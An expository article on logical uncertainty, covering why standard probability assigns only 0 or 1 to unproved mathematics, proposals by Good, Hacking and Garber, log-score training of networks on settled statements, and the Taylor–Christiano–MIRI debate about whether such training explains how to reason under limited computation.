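# Logical uncertainty and neural networks that predict mathematical truth

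## Why probability theory has no place for unproved mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what a person already knows, but which that person has not had the time or means to work out. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and sees the board may still be unsure whether White can force a win. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, also describes it as uncertainty about computations. It differs from uncertainty about tomorrow's weather because the person already has all the facts needed and only has to work out the answer. Statisticians and philosophers have studied the subject since at least 1950, and computer scientists have taken it up because every reasoning machine has limited time. Some researchers look for a formal theory of what good probabilities for unproved statements would be. Others train a neural network on statements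 with known answers and use it to predict the rest.

The usual example is a distant digit of pi. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, which nobody has the computing power to find. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the definition of pi fixes the digit and nothing about it is random. Nobody can justify the 1/10 by proof either, because it is still an open problem whether pi is normal in base 10, which would imply that every digit appears equally often in the long run. Mathematicians still make such judgments. For example, before trying any divisors, they can reasonably give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>.

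### The implication argument

Standard probability theory rules these judgments out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists three axioms for sentences of a formal language. No probability is negative. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

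The trouble arises because a statement is never more probable than anything it implies. For any sentence B, "B or not-B" is a logical truth and its two halves exclude each other, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1, and no probability exceeds 1. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so the probability of "A or not-B" is P(A) + 1 − P(B). This cannot exceed 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B).

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, and a statement that arithmetic proves follows from any statement whatever, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. Either way the only permitted probabilities are 1 and 0. (Strictly,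 the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic and not from logic alone. But a proof uses finitely many axioms, and for anyone certain of those axioms their conjunction has probability 1 and implies the digit.)

Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The reasoner's probabilities must also be coherent, which means that they agree with the laws of probability and with all logical relations between the statements. The traditional defence of coherence is that a person with incoherent probabilities will accept some set of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world. This is a serious charge for empirical matters but much less serious for mathematics because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor does not.

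### Which statements coherence leaves open

Coherence allows some mathematical statements to have probabilities between 0 and 1, but these exceptions are of little help. Yuan explains them with a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. According to the theorem, coherent probabilities that give the axioms probability 1 correspond exactly to ways of drawing a model at random, where a statement's probability is the chance that it holds in the model drawn. A provable statement holds in every model, so its probability is 1. Only a statement that holds in some models and fails in others can have a probability between 0 and 1.

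That sorts mathematical statements into three kinds:

- Some a feasible computation settles. An ordinary computer finds the 87,653rd digit of pi almost at once.
- Some only an infeasible computation settles. A finite procedure for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit exists, but nobody can run it to the end.
- Some the axioms neither prove nor refute. If Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, then it cannot prove its own consistency, and some of its models contain what looks from inside like a proof of a contradiction.

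Coherent probabilities allow doubt about whether the axioms are consistent, but not about the value of a digit that could be computed. A reasoner with a deadline needs nearly the opposite, because most of the doubt it can reduce by further work concerns statements that have a proof or refutation it has not yet found. For a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, one may not even know whether the axioms decide it.

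A coherent reasoner also can't learn anything by calculating the digits of pi, because it gave each digit its final probability at the start. But if it comes to accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can discard the models in which that is false, and its other probabilities may shift.

### Good, Hacking and Garber

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, illustrated the difficulty with the millionth digit of pi, which nobody had then calculated. He wrote that for betting purposes it is natural to give a 7 a probability of about 1/10, but his own theory forced him to reject that judgment. He therefore weakened one axiom. The original made any two equivalent statements equally probable; the replacement does so only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 only once someone has proved it, and a set of beliefs that contains a contradiction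 becomes unreasonable only when someone finds the contradiction. Good thought the matter was practical, since applied mathematicians routinely take a convergent sequence to be near its limit because the last three terms are close together, and chess players save time by acting on claims they consider very likely.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking added an argument about the cost of computation. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. A theory of sensible betting should not recommend this. Hacking proposed making coherence relative to what the person knows, so that a bet counts as a sure loss only if the person's knowledge of logic rules out winning it.

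Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued that assuming logical omniscience damages the theory in a core application, the confirmation of scientific hypotheses. Most users of probability had long treated the assumption as a harmless idealisation, like a frictionless plane. Garber started from a problem raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Let h be the theory and e the anomaly. Since everyone already knew e, P(e) = 1, and therefore P(h given e) = P(h). By the rules of probability, the anomaly could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory, but it did.

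Garber argued that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h entails e, a discovery that a logically omniscient reasoner can never make. A theory of empirical learning therefore needs an account of logical learning too. Garber also found the standard view absurd, because not knowing the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

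He did not think Good's approach could fill the gap. Suppose a scientist gives h a probability of 0.4 and "h and e" a probability of 0.3, and then learns that h entails e. The two probabilities must now be equal. The scientist may lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or move both to 0.5, and Good's rule gives no reason to prefer any of these. In the Mercury case, the two probabilities are already equal because P(e) = 1, so learning of the entailment changes nothing.

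Garber instead kept coherence and narrowed the set of statements to which it applies. His language contains only the hypotheses and evidence under study, plus sentences of the form "h entails e", each treated as a single unit with no internal structure. The probability assignment can therefore treat such a sentence as true in some states of the world and false in others, so a bet against it is not a sure loss. To preserve some of the meaning of "entails", Garber added the condition that B must be true whenever A and "A entails B" are both true. He proved that some coherent assignment meets this condition and still gives every entailment sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except in the trivial case where a tautology is supposed to entail a contradiction. Learning an entailment then works like learning anything else, and it raises confidence in h exactly when the reasoner thought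 the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false.

The philosopher David Corfield gives an example from mathematics in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure it is right. If it is, it must give the known area of a flat ring when the height is set to zero. If there is also a 10% chance that the formula is wrong but still passes this test, the probability of passing is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the formula passes, the person's confidence in it should therefore rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

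Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence and that a straightforward classical solution exists. Even if he is right about Mercury, a classical theory still assigns probability 0 or 1 to every claim about the digits of pi, so the objection from unproved mathematics remains.

The more important weakness here is that all three proposals allow uncertainty about unproved mathematics without specifying which probabilities to choose. Good's axiom allows a person to give each value of the distant digit a probability of 1/10, but it also allows 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each of the others. Garber's unstructured sentences can take any probabilities, and he observed that each further constraint brings logical omniscience closer again. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rule until someone has proved the implication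 leaves open what the probability should be before then. Their answer, logical induction, drops the demand that no bookmaker can ever win and substitutes a weaker one about bookmakers with limited computing time.

### Scoring probabilities against known answers

A more modest way to tell good probabilities from bad ones is to wait for the answers. A forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the statements given probability p turn out true. The log score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a statement probability 0.9 gets a penalty of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if it proves true, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if it proves false.

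Two forecasters assign probabilities to the ten statements "n is prime" for the odd numbers n from 1,001 to 1,019. Three of the statements are true. The first forecaster knows only how common primes are among odd numbers of this size, roughly 2/ln 1,000 or 0.29, and assigns 0.3 to every statement. The second checks whether 3 or 5 divides n, and assigns 0 if either does and 0.5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Prime? | First forecaster | Penalty for each | Second forecaster | Penalty for each |
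|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,009; 1,013; 1,019 | Yes | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1,001; 1,003; 1,007 | No | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1,005; 1,011; 1,015; 1,017 | No | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |
| Total penalty | | | 6.11 | | 4.16 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Three of the ten statements the first put at 0.3 are true, as are three of the six the second put at 0.5. Calibration therefore can't distinguish them, but the second forecaster, who did some arithmetic, gets a better log score. The log score also penalises false confidence heavily. If the second forecaster had thought 1,001 (which is 7 × 11 × 13) looked prime and given it 0.99, the penalty on that number would have been 4.61, and the total of 8.07 would have been worse than the first forecaster's.

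Both are also incoherent, because the axioms of arithmetic prove or disprove all ten statements, and a coherent forecaster who is certain of the axioms would give each statement a probability of 0 or 1. That forecaster would score exactly zero, the best possible log score. The same forecaster is therefore ideal by both standards, but only the log score ranks forecasters who fall short.

The log score also rewards honesty. Suppose a fraction q of some group of statements is true, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart gives them all probability p. The average penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true frequency.

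### Training a network to give probabilities

This property makes the log score a natural target for training a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a statement encoded as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear function between them. The result is a number z, which the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns into a probability p between 0 and 1. The weights start random. In supervised training, a program supplies examples with known answers, which here are statements that someone has already settled by proof or computation. The program computes the log score of the network's outputs, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter that score, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. For a single example, the derivative of the score with respect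 to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a confident mistake changes the weights much more than a small error does. After many rounds, the developers test the network on settled statements that they held back from training.

Training produces a learned predictor. A network trained on many odd numbers near 1,000 would give each one a probability of about 0.3, like the first forecaster, if it did not learn to tell primes from composites. If it learned to detect divisibility by 3 and 5, it could match the second forecaster. The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi cannot be a training example, because nobody knows the answer needed to compute a penalty.

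## The argument that a trained network only relocates the question

The researcher Jessica Taylor argued that training a network to predict mathematics does not explain how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to unproved statements. The trained network assigns the probabilities, but its developers usually can't explain what it learned to do. In Taylor's view, this moves the original confusion into the network without resolving it.

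Taylor made this argument while describing a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has done much of the formal work on logical uncertainty. Both wanted advanced AI systems to pursue human aims. Christiano looked for ways to align "messy" systems, such as those produced by adjusting a network's weights. MIRI's leading researchers wanted to build on principles that people understand, as Bayesian statistics builds on probability theory. Taylor listed the intuitions behind each side, and the point about black boxes is one of the six she listed for MIRI's side.

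The argument rests on Taylor's view that when a question seems hopeless, it often helps to ask what algorithm in a person's head would produce the confusion. One of her examples of a successful algorithm is minimax, a procedure for two-player games. The player considers each possible move, then the opponent's best reply, and so on to the end of the game, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Someone could have discovered minimax by noticing what people do when they think ahead. It also explains why a program that approximates it makes a particular move. Taylor thought that a similar account of logical uncertainty could lead to much more principled algorithms.

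Taylor also listed the opposite intuition, which supports Christiano's approach, that good reasoning may be as messy as biology. Evolution is a simple principle, but few simple rules describe the details of an organism. AI researchers have often tried to formalise how people do something, and the resulting programs have not always been the most capable. The success of deep learning suggests that machines usually acquire good rules of reasoning best by learning them. If that is right, a trained network may contain no compact theory to find. Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling and remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach, so she was arguing for work on theory without claiming that training fails.

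### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

Taylor also distinguished two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning is what the system does by algorithms its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning is produced by those algorithms, but the designers do not, by default, understand it as an algorithm. One of her examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its top-level reasoning includes Monte Carlo tree search, practice games against itself, and the adjustment of network weights. Its subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network computes from a board position, which might include predictions of where each move will lead.

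Go involves the same logical uncertainty as chess, since nobody can calculate who would win from most positions under perfect play. Tree search deals with this by keeping a record of the positions it has examined, with an average result for each. In each round the program does the following:

1. It follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves with good averages and moves it has rarely tried.
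2. When it reaches a new position, it estimates who will win from there.
3. It adds that estimate to the average of every position along the line.

Suppose the average for a move is 0.6 after 1,000 rounds and 0.8 after 10,000, because the program has found a strong continuation. The board is the same and no information has arrived from outside. The program changed its estimate purely by calculating, which a coherent reasoner who knows the rules can never do. (The average is not strictly the probability of a win under perfect play, since it also includes lines with poor moves.)

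Taylor conceded that tree search already handles part of logical uncertainty without a full formal theory, and that this had not yet caused problems. She also thought that tree search and self-play explain most of AlphaGo's performance. That makes AlphaGo a weak precedent for a network that predicts mathematical truth directly. The top level of such a system consists of a way to encode statements, a log score, and a rule for adjusting weights. None of these describes how to judge a conjecture, so all the judging happens in the part nobody understands. A network that guides a search for proofs would be closer to AlphaGo.

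The charge that a network only relocates the question combines four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

- The network does not predict well.
- Nobody knows why it predicts well.
- Nobody can trust it on statements that nobody can check.
- It does not say what the right probability is.

### How well the network predicts

Developers can test the claim that the network predicts poorly by comparing its log score on held-out statements with that of a mathematician, a rule of thumb, or an algorithm derived from a theory. The result may vary by kind of statement, but developers do not need to understand the network's weights to obtain it.

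Taylor's argument applies even if the network predicts well. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, told her he expected that people could build highly capable systems without understanding good reasoning, and that he would be less worried if they couldn't. A good log score therefore does not address MIRI's concern about powerful systems that work for reasons nobody knows.

Taylor hopes for more principled algorithms. If "more principled" means better as well as easier to understand, an algorithm derived from a theory of logical uncertainty would have to achieve a lower log score than a trained network with the same computing time. Without such an algorithm, Taylor's hope is not evidence against networks.

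### Why the network predicts well

Prime numbers show what an explanation would add. Suppose a network trained on numbers near 1,000 gives each number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 a probability of about 0.54 of being prime, and gives the others 0. The explanation is that about 1 in ln N of the numbers near N are prime, and 8 out of every 30 numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. Every prime above 5 is among those 8, so the chance that one of them is prime is about (30/8)/ln N, or 3.75/ln N. This is about 0.54 near 1,000 and 0.016 near 10<sup>100</sup>. Someone who knows only that the network scores well near 1,000 can't tell whether it learned this formula or just the number 0.54, which would be far too high near 10<sup>100</sup>.

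Defenders of training can reply that researchers can inspect a network's weights, and that an explanation found there would be just as good as one found before training. They can also question whether a formal theory would explain the network at all. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes between possible aims of MIRI's research programme on "highly reliable agent design", which covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and related subjects. One aim is a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand. A much more demanding aim is a theory that predicts the behaviour of any system, including one trained by methods nobody understands.

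Taylor's hope for principled algorithms requires only a theory of how to build them. That theory could be complete and still leave an existing network as hard to understand as before. People would then have an alternative to the network, but it would help only if it performed well enough for them to use.

Soares argued for seeking a theory anyway in a reply to Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had written a sceptical assessment of MIRI's work. Soares wrote that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world is uncertain both about facts and about the consequences of facts it already has. Designers who understand only the first kind of uncertainty, he argued, will have to settle many important design decisions by guesswork and trial and error. MIRI studied logical uncertainty for this reason, rather than because it had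 a particular accident in mind. Soares expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help people choose and assess methods, as Bayesian justifications do in machine learning.

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, agreed that existing formal descriptions of reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design, explain or repair one. Approximating an ideal theory on a real computer might destroy the properties that made it attractive. Even if one could describe a network as approximating an ideal reasoner, the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

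Dewey put some numbers on these doubts:

| Claim about MIRI's programme as a whole | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| It will apply to early advanced AI systems | roughly 25% |
| If it matures and little other alignment research happens, it will significantly help people build aligned systems | about 20% |
| It will be very helpful, given the other research people are likely to do | about 10% |

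He relied partly on the views of seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who reviewed five MIRI papers and mostly saw little potential in the work compared with other safety research. He also gave weight to MIRI researchers' disagreement with him, and he still wanted someone to fund part of the programme because few others would.

These figures don't measure the value of a theory of logical uncertainty alone. Dewey listed such a theory among the parts of the programme that might be necessary for reliable systems, though he thought this unlikely. He also expected the programme to be least applicable if advanced AI resembled the machine learning of 2017. Leading systems in 2026 are still neural networks, which supports his doubts. Soares's case is harder to test because he predicts a general improvement in understanding rather than a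 specific failure that the theory would prevent.

### Statements nobody can check

Taylor called a task a "learning problem" if people could score a system's answer with less than about two weeks of work. This includes predicting the 87,653rd digit of pi but not the 10<sup>100</sup>th. A network's good record on checkable digits is direct evidence about how well it predicts similar digits. Whether it is also evidence about digits too distant to check depends on whether the network's method carries over to them. Christiano has stressed that when new questions are recognisably different from the training examples, the examples can't show which networks' methods will carry over.

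However, people trust reasoning that they can't check case by case. Taylor pointed out that scientists make predictions about distant galaxies whose state they can't observe directly. She took this as evidence that simple rules of reasoning can work on tasks where people don't get quick feedback. The open problem is how to know that a network has learned such rules.

In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, Christiano argued that logical inductors, MIRI's main formal model of reasoning about mathematics, have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. He said the same of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable explanations of the data and favours the simple ones. As far as he could tell, the most promising solutions would apply to both the formal methods and ordinary machine learning. If he is right, the difficulty of trusting unchecked answers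 is a reason to work on reliability in general, not a reason to prefer formal theories to trained networks.

Dewey suggested that a system could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and then become less confident or consult people more. In mathematics, a network might move its probabilities towards a simple base rate when a statement looks unlike anything in its training. This would limit the damage from confident mistakes. But the network would also have to learn to recognise unfamiliar statements, and a hard conjecture can look very much like an easy theorem.

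### What the right probability is

The best reply to the last claim is that a loss function is itself a specification. The developers choose a collection of statements and a penalty such as the log score, and the right probabilities are those that minimize the average penalty. This definition is exact even if nobody ever understands the weights.

The problem with the definition is that it gives 0 or 1 for every provable or refutable statement unless it also limits what the predictor can work out. The two forecasters who gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 that 1,009 is prime each did as well as their arithmetic allowed, but an unlimited predictor would have got the best log score by answering 1. The intermediate probabilities therefore come from the forecasters' limits rather than from the score.

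A developer could set the limit at whatever a network of a given size can compute. That standard is definite, but the developer would need a reason for choosing that size, and nobody can easily tell how close training has come to the best such network. A more general standard would be the best prediction any method could make in a given amount of time. Anyone who worked out that standard and its consequences would be developing a theory of logical uncertainty, so the reply about loss functions is correct but incomplete.

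*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a loss as a specification to a system that would assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Its training data would separate facts, such as measurements, proved statements and the outputs of computations, from records that someone made a claim. The aim is a predictor that reports honest probabilities and has no stake in the consequences. The paper sets out requirements and arguments for such a system but does not report building one.

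The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by starting with a prior probability for each possible causal model of the world and updating on the data. The prior might, for example, favour models with short descriptions. The training loss must be zero when the predictor's answers all match the posterior and positive otherwise. For a question such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a particular day in 2030, the posterior may well lie between 0 and 1. But when a statement can be proved or disproved from the data, the posterior is 0 or 1 however long the deduction would take, so the target is logically omniscient about such statements.

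Bengio and colleagues recognise that a real predictor will fall short of this. They call the resulting doubt computational uncertainty and treat it as an approximation error that shrinks with more computing. An example in the paper is a statement of the form "the posterior probability of y given x is less than b". The data and the prior determine whether this is true, so the target assigns it a probability of 0 or 1. The trained predictor may assign a value in between because the exact posterior takes too much computing to work out.

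The formal results assume that training converges, meaning that the predictor's answers come within a shrinking distance of the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions people will ask. Under this assumption, confident errors provably become rare. With the tolerance set at 0.1, a confident error is an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or an answer below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. An answer that is slightly off can still be used to bound the posterior. If the error is at most 0.05, an answer between 0.65 and 0.85 means that the posterior is between 0.6 and 0.9.

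This works for the weather but is little help with unproved mathematics. If a conjecture can be proved or disproved from the data, the target is 0 or 1, so an answer of 0.6 is off by at least 0.4. A predictor with an error of at most 0.05 would never give that answer. An answer of 0.6 can therefore only mean that the predictor is not yet close to the target on this question, and the guarantee does not explain why 0.6 would be a better interim answer than 0.8. The rule against confident errors doesn't explain it either, because a predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would never break that rule.

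The loss could distinguish between interim answers, as the log score does, but the paper's requirement specifies only where the loss reaches zero. Two losses that meet the requirement can rank the same pair of imperfect predictors differently. The proposal thus specifies the answer for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but not the interim answers a reasoner should give with less.

That gap matters less for the paper's main safety result, which does not assume convergence. The result bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. For accuracy, Bengio and colleagues propose wide safety margins, refusing to answer when uncertainty is large, and a second trained component that suggests intermediate statements for the predictor to assess. In mathematics,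 these statements could form a proof sketch, and a good sketch might justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate guess would. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how large the computational uncertainty is for a given amount of computing.

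## What training on settled statements determines

A loss function specifies probabilities only together with a collection of statements and a limit on computing, and developers who train a network have to choose both. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. They draw statements at random from some source, such as a program that writes arithmetic sentences.
2. They run a fixed method, such as a proof search or a direct calculation, on each statement for at most a set number of steps.
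3. They keep the statements that the method proved or refuted and label each one true or false.
4. They adjust the network's weights to lower its average log score on the labelled statements.

Mathematicians already do something similar with tables of results that took a long time to compute. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024) describes how they train a network on about 90% of the table and test it on the other 10%. If its output matches well, they try the network on cases outside the table, including some where the exact algorithm would be very slow or might never stop.

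### What the log score rewards

A forecaster who can't tell the statements in a group apart does best by giving them all a probability equal to the fraction q that are true. The same applies to a network when nothing it computes separates the statements, so that they all get the same probability p. Since −q ln p equals q ln(q/p) − q ln q, and the other term of the average penalty splits in the same way, the penalty is the sum of two parts:

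- the divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))
- the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Only the divergence depends on p. It is zero when p = q and positive for any other p, so a network that outputs the true frequency still has an expected loss equal to the entropy.

The two forecasters who judged the ten odd numbers from 1,001 to 1,019 had total penalties of 6.11 and 4.16. Both reported the true frequency in each of their groups, so their divergence was zero and the whole penalty was entropy. A forecaster who gave all ten numbers a probability of 0.5 would have a penalty of 6.93, of which 0.82 is divergence. Training can remove the 0.82 by moving that shared probability from 0.5 to 0.3. To get below 6.11, the network has to split the group, for example by testing for divisibility by 3 and 5.

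Enough computation would separate the true statements from the false ones in any group of provable and refutable statements, so the entropy left after training measures computation that the network has not done. In weather forecasting, by contrast, some entropy may remain however good the forecaster is.

This derivation applies to the average over everything the source might produce, not over the training examples. A network large enough to memorise its examples could put each one in its own group and have almost zero loss on them without learning anything about other statements. Developers test on held-out statements to catch this.

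### Distribution, inputs and computing time

How often the statements in a group are true depends on where they came from. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model for code on 115 programs that always stop and 115 that can run forever. It notes that real software typically has hundreds or thousands of loops that end for every one that doesn't. Suppose a predictor trained on an even mix correctly gives a certain kind of loop a 0.9 probability of never ending, or odds of 9 to 1. In software with one endless loop per thousand that end, and the same mix of kinds within each group, the odds for identical code would be 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.009.

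Developers can handle this if they know which mix of statements the predictor will be given, but there is no obvious mix for a single famous conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a famous conjecture, a claim about the zeros of functions, and a claim that has survived long computer checks. The fraction of true statements may differ between these classes, and the log score gives no reason to choose one of them.

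The probability also depends on what the network receives as input. Buzzard gives the example of elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. The rank of a curve is a whole number that measures, roughly, how many independent solutions it has in fractions. A team led by Yang-Hui He had limited success in predicting the rank from the coefficients of the equation. When the team supplied the first few hundred coefficients of an associated function, called a modular form, the success rate rose well above 90%. The equation already determines the rank, so the new inputs added no facts about the curve, only the results of calculations that the network had failed to perform.

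The mathematician Geordie Williamson has suggested why the equation is a poor input. A small change to it can change the rank, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph does not change whether it shows a bicycle. For example, y² = x³ + 37 has rank two and y² = x³ + 38 has rank one, and understanding one equation does not help in understanding the other.

More computing time changes the answer too. A network that can detect factors of 2, 3 and 5 should give 1,009 a probability of about 0.54 of being prime. If extra layers let it detect factors of 7 as well, it can exclude multiples of 7 from the group of numbers it treats like 1,009, and the best output rises to about 0.63. Both answers are right given what each network can compute. The theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators is meant to remove this dependence on a particular network by defining a best prediction for efficient methods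 as a whole.

### Labels from running programs

The labelling method can change the question the network learns to answer. For example, developers can settle many statements of the form "this program eventually halts" by running each program for a fixed time, although Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide all of them. If a program stops within that time, its statement is true, but a program still running at the end might stop later or never, so its statement remains unsettled.

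Every labelled statement is therefore true. The network minimises its loss by answering 1 to every statement, including those about programs that loop forever. It then gets a perfect log score on the held-out statements, because they also came from programs that stopped.

The developers could count a timeout as "no" instead. Suppose the network can't tell apart 1,000 programs, of which 600 halt within the time limit, 150 halt later and 250 never halt. The best outputs are then:

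| Treatment of timeouts | Best output | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the program | 1 | Share that halt, among programs that halted in time |
| Count it as "no" | 0.6 | Share that halt in time |
| Wait for the true answer (impossible in general) | 0.75 | Share that ever halt |

Counting timeouts as "no" gives the probability that a program halts within the time limit. This is lower than the probability that it ever halts by exactly the share of programs that halt late. The fraction of timed-out programs that eventually halt is more useful than 0.75, the fraction of all programs that halt. Anyone who wants to know whether a program halts can run it for the time limit first, so the predictor matters only for the 400 programs that time out. Of these, 150 eventually halt, a fraction of 0.375.

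The same thing happens with any statement that a search can settle in only one direction. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search for counterexamples can refute a claim of this form but can never confirm it. A network trained on claims labelled by such searches would learn to classify them all as false.

Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, trained a classifier on labels of this kind. They generated 950 programs in C and 950 in Python, ran each on many inputs, and labelled a program nonterminating if any run reached the time limit. These labels can be wrong in both directions, since a slow program may eventually stop and an untested input may cause an endless loop. They also tested the classifier on 249 labelled C programs from a software verification competition. Their better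 network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, which means it ranks a randomly chosen pair of one terminating and one nonterminating program correctly about 93% of the time.

That suggests small test programs that halt usually do so soon. It is weaker evidence that the network's probabilities are accurate, because the measure depends only on how the network ranks the programs. A network that gave every program too low a chance of halting could get the same result.

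Developers can get more reliable "no" labels from proofs. For example, a program that takes no further input and returns to exactly the same state must loop forever. Adding such programs makes the labels less one-sided, but the training set still lacks programs that don't stop soon and can't be proved to loop.

Copet and colleagues took their programs from collections that were already labeled. To claim that a program can run forever, the model had to name an input on which the program never stops, and it earned credit only if the program ran for more than five seconds on that input. The existing label took priority, so a program that ran for 7.5 million years and then stopped would still count as terminating. Always answering "terminates" would score 0.5, while the model scored about 0.94 when it reasoned before answering. Copet and colleagues had expected the task to be harder, and they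 warn that the programs were small and self-contained.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the same competition. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, classified nearly all of them correctly. For each program it called nonterminating, it also had to describe an infinite run in a form that a checker could verify. These descriptions passed the check for only about 41% of the nonterminating programs that GPT-5 identified correctly. All the models did worse on longer programs.

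The model was thus right about many more statements than it could prove, which is what people want from a predictor of unproved mathematics. But Sultan and colleagues could count its correct answers only because someone else had already settled the questions.

### Christiano's objection

In *Learning and logic*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano objects to supervised learning mainly because it depends on known answers. Developers can train the network only on sentences simple enough for them to judge true or false, but they want to use it on sentences too complex for them to judge. To succeed, the network would need what Christiano calls a strong form of transfer learning, carrying over what it learned on one kind of question to another. He is sceptical of relying on this in a domain "where it is impossible to even tell whether they are generalizing correctly".

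Christiano thought such generalisation plausible for simple functions like multiplication. But judging arbitrary mathematical sentences draws on many cognitive abilities, and he expected any good estimator to be complicated and messy. He would not be surprised if many networks that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones.

He also considered training on people's best guesses about the hard sentences. If r is the average probability that people assign to the statements in a group, then, as in the derivation above, the average penalty for an output of p is −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = r. Averaging may cancel the random errors of individual mathematicians, and a copy of expert judgment that is quick to consult could be useful. But if the experts give 0.9 to a class of conjectures and only half of them are true, the network will learn to output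 0.9.

Christiano thought hand-written logical rules lagged far behind supervised learning, so he did not propose returning to them. Formal logic is often a poor way to store what one knows. Someone who learns several facts about the order of X, Y and Z, for example, should probably place the three on a line instead of listing every inequality. Christiano wanted a method that could learn its own representations without requiring developers to take its answers in hard cases on faith. He sketched one in which a second learner looks for inconsistencies in the first learner's probabilities.

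Taylor discussed the same problem in *what does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*. She proposed a test of whether developers can check a component's behaviour. Suppose they have ten candidates, one good and nine that could be anything. The behaviour is testable if they can produce a component about as good as the good one with a reasonable amount of extra resources.

Developers can check a network that predicts what a person would answer after a few minutes of thought. They can't ask the person every question, but when two candidate networks disagree, they can ask the question that divides them. They can't settle the disagreement between ten networks that agree on every easy mathematical statement but differ on the hard ones, because nobody can look up the answers to the hard ones. Taylor shared Christiano's pessimism about training on settled statements but did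 not think it hopeless, since hard calculations are at least analogous to easy ones.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose the labelling method settles a fraction c of a group of statements, and a fraction q of the settled statements are true. If a fraction u of the unsettled statements are true, the fraction true in the whole group is cq + (1 − c)u. The training data give estimates of c and q but no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall fraction could therefore be anywhere from cq to cq + (1 − c).

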